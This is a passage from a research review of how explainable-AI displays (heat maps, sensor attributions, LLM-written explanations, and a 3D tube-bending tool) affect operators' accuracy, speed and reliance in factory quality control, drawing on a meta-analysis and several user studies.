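In the second experiment, when the AI recognised a faulty mould, a correct box reduced the error rate by 30.8 points and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. As a rough estimate, boxes would therefore help on average as long as fewer than about 55 percent of them were misplaced. This assumes that people react the same way however often the boxes are wrong, which is unlikely. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on highlights that were usually right, and so made more wrong decisions when a highlight was wrong.

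### Little gain beyond the prediction

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all measuring how accurately people chose between given answers. Haag expressed each effect as a standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

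People who received both a prediction and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this support would do better than about 70 percent of people without it. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

People who received an explanation with the prediction scored 0.09 higher than those who received only the prediction, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.16. The average person with an explanation would do better than about 54 percent of those without one, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The comparison covered 7,706 participants, so too little data alone does not explain the small effect.

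Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Attributions and similar explanations had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these figures were too uncertain to rank the three. Operators in an earlier study preferred counterfactuals combined with feature importance, but these results give no reason to expect that combination to improve their accuracy.

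Haag estimated that about half of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Most of that variation came from five unusual results, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. On the same scale, the effect in the electronics factory works out at about 1.0, roughly ten times the average. It may be larger because a worker can check a marked spot on a circuit board at a glance, which is not possible in many other tasks. Workers who saw only the score also did unusually badly compared with the AI, which may have left more room for an explanation to help.

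The meta-analysis covers accuracy but not speed, workload or what people learn over time. It excludes tasks in which people choose a value on a continuous scale, such as a pressure, and experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, such as the one with chocolate bars. Even so, a plant should not assume that adding an explanation to an accurate prediction will improve decisions.

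### What an operator can take in during a cycle

Workers in the electronics factory took about five seconds per board to look at the image, the score and any heat map, and make a decision. This supports the earlier assumption that an operator needs about five seconds to read a simple explanation. A ranked list of ten sensors with decimal scores would probably take longer, but none of these studies timed one.

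A single named cause is the quickest explanation to read, but the chocolate experiments suggest that an operator who sees only "packing pressure" may check the pressure, find it normal and stop looking. Müller and colleagues describe research on medical images in which, compared with fainter markings, a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people find tumours inside it but made them worse at finding those outside.

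Attribution methods also name the wrong device too often for operators to treat the first result as certain, as the water plant tests showed. Displaying a second candidate adds little reading and reminds the operator that the first may be wrong. It would be most useful when the two have similar attributions, because sampling error could then have determined which ranked first.

The units also matter. An attribution for a weight prediction is in grams, which an operator can understand. A model that classifies parts as good or defective often gives attributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a defect, which mean little to most people. A screen could use the attribution only to choose which reading to show, then display that reading beside its usual range, such as "Packing pressure 280 bar, normally 298–304". The operator can check both numbers on the machine. This would avoid showing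 the raw scores that the grinding-roll experts found unhelpful.

If operators saw an explanation for every part, they would soon stop noticing them. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) worked with car, aerospace and coating companies. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, they warn of "explanation fatigue" when a system keeps repeating itself, and propose showing operators details after an alert or on request. They also worry that workers who depend on automation will gradually lose the ability to question its decisions, an effect that an hour-long experiment cannot measure.

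Aharari suggests varying how much detail the screen shows according to the model's confidence. Above 90 percent confidence, the screen would show only whether the part is acceptable. Between 60 and 90 percent, it would add a faint marking, and below 60 percent it would automatically show the full evidence. When a mistake would be especially serious, the full evidence would appear at any confidence up to 90 percent. Aharari developed the idea from two systems for inspecting packaged and frozen food but has not yet tested it with users. Its main weakness is that models can be confident and wrong, and the operator would then see the least evidence when it was most needed.

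Operators may also take a missing explanation as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the half of the chocolate experiment with boxes, participants approved good moulds slightly faster, even though these images had no box. They also overlooked 50.9 percent of the faults that the AI had missed, compared with 43.1 percent without boxes, although that difference could be due to chance. A plant that explains only alarms should therefore tell operators that a part can be faulty even if no alarm appears.

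### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn an attribution into a sentence, which is easier to read than a table of scores but can also make a weak reason sound convincing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

Marusich, Dhooghe et al. (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person earned more than a certain amount or whether they would pass a course. All participants saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time. Three quarters also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive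 style.

The explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate. Those who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. Further analysis suggested that they followed both its right and its wrong predictions more often, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. Extremely persuasive explanations made participants slower to decide. Marusich and colleagues began timing only after the whole text had appeared, so the real delay was longer than they measured.

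*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a somewhat better result from a different experiment. Written explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overruled 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

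Neither experiment involved factory workers. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the language model also made the predictions itself, instead of describing attributions from a separate model. Text based on exact attributions might be more reliable, but readers could still accept it too easily.

*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a model that predicts whether a robot will place a screw correctly. The system looks up facts about the robot, the data and the model in a database, and GPT-4o writes the answer. Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers intended for a worker and eight intended for a developer. Their ratings for helpfulness and clarity were mostly medium to high, but their ratings for the length of the worker's answers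 fell as the questions became more complex.

The raters were not production workers and did not use the answers to make decisions. The team had also checked beforehand that every answer was factually correct, which nobody could do for each part on a moving line. Unsupported claims can be missed, as the word "stable" was in the text for the grinding roll.

Length is also a problem. At a common reading speed of about four words a second, a 40-word paragraph takes ten seconds to read, as long as a whole moulding cycle. For routine alarms, a fixed sentence with the current readings filled in is quicker to produce and cannot introduce new claims. Longer text is better suited to an engineer who has time to question it.

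### Sensor data is harder to check than an image

A heat map shows an inspector where the evidence is. If it marks a missing component, the inspector can see that the component is missing. Operators can't confirm an attribution for sensor data this way. They can check that motor power is high, but not whether it is a cause or a symptom.

Operators also make a different kind of decision from inspectors. An inspector approves or rejects a part that already exists, and the right answer is usually visible. An operator who responds to a predicted defect must choose which setting to change and by how much. The result appears only in later parts, when the material or temperature may also have changed. A wrong adjustment can spoil many more parts than a wrong inspection, which usually affects one.

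The size of the benefit in the electronics factory is therefore a poor guide to how much attributions would help on a moulding machine. The harm in the chocolate experiments may be more relevant, because it came from people searching less after receiving a cue. If a model correctly predicts a defect but the attribution names the wrong setting, the operator may check that setting, find it normal and dismiss the alarm. This resembles the effect of a misplaced box, though no experiment described here has tested it.

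Studies of sensor data have mostly collected opinions. The two experts in the crimping study, for example, rated the phases of the force curve but made no decisions with the display. Marusich and colleagues used a task that is like reading sensor data in one respect: participants judged a table of values that they could not check by looking at an object. Explanations did not improve their accuracy, but members of the public predicting incomes are a weak substitute for operators who know their machine.

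### Trying settings on a tube-bending model

*Explainable Machine Learning and 3D Visualization for Rotary Tube Bending* (Yazdani, Knoche and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the task of choosing machine settings. When a machine bends a metal tube and releases it, the tube straightens slightly, which engineers call springback. Bending can also flatten or wrinkle the tube. The team had trained a random forest on 162 computer simulations to predict these effects from five inputs, such as the tube's wall thickness and the speed of the collet, which holds the tube.

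Users of the tool move five sliders and see the predicted shape of the tube in 3D, without attributions. The picture changes within milliseconds because the team calculated every prediction in advance. Yazdani and colleagues argue that the tool suits forming engineers better than SHAP scores because engineers judge a bend by its shape, but the team did not compare the two.

Sixteen experts from industry and research tried the tool online. Thirteen were engineers, one was a technician, and only four were familiar with machine learning. They had three tasks, with no time limit:

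| Task | Experts who succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise springback | 14 of 16 | 261 s |
| Get the best tube shape | 14 of 16 | 150 s |
| Achieve both | 10 of 16 | 162 s |

Although both results were 14, the springback result is more impressive because it required setting three sliders correctly. For the best shape, either a thick wall or a low collet speed was enough. If those two sliders had three positions each, as the values in the study suggest, random settings would have succeeded more than half the time.

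The experts succeeded if they found settings that the model predicted to be good, but nobody tested those settings on a real tube. The study also had no control group, so it cannot show whether the experts would have done as well with a table of predictions or their own experience. The tasks took minutes, which is acceptable for planning a bend or setting up a machine but too long for a decision within a ten-second cycle.

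The lower success rate on the combined task matters because real adjustments usually involve conflicting goals. For example, a thin wall reduced springback, but a thick one improved the shape. The experts could see the effect of each change but not how to balance the two goals, and a few asked for the tool to recommend suitable ranges.

The experts liked the tool. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.50 to the statement that industry could use it, but only 3.75 to the statement that it helped them understand the model's predictions. The seven with more than ten years' experience in tube bending averaged 4.32 across all the statements, slightly higher than the others' 4.11. But only three of the seven succeeded at the combined task, compared with seven of the other nine. The groups are too small to show that experience was a disadvantage, but the ratings alone would have suggested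 that the tool worked better for the more experienced group.
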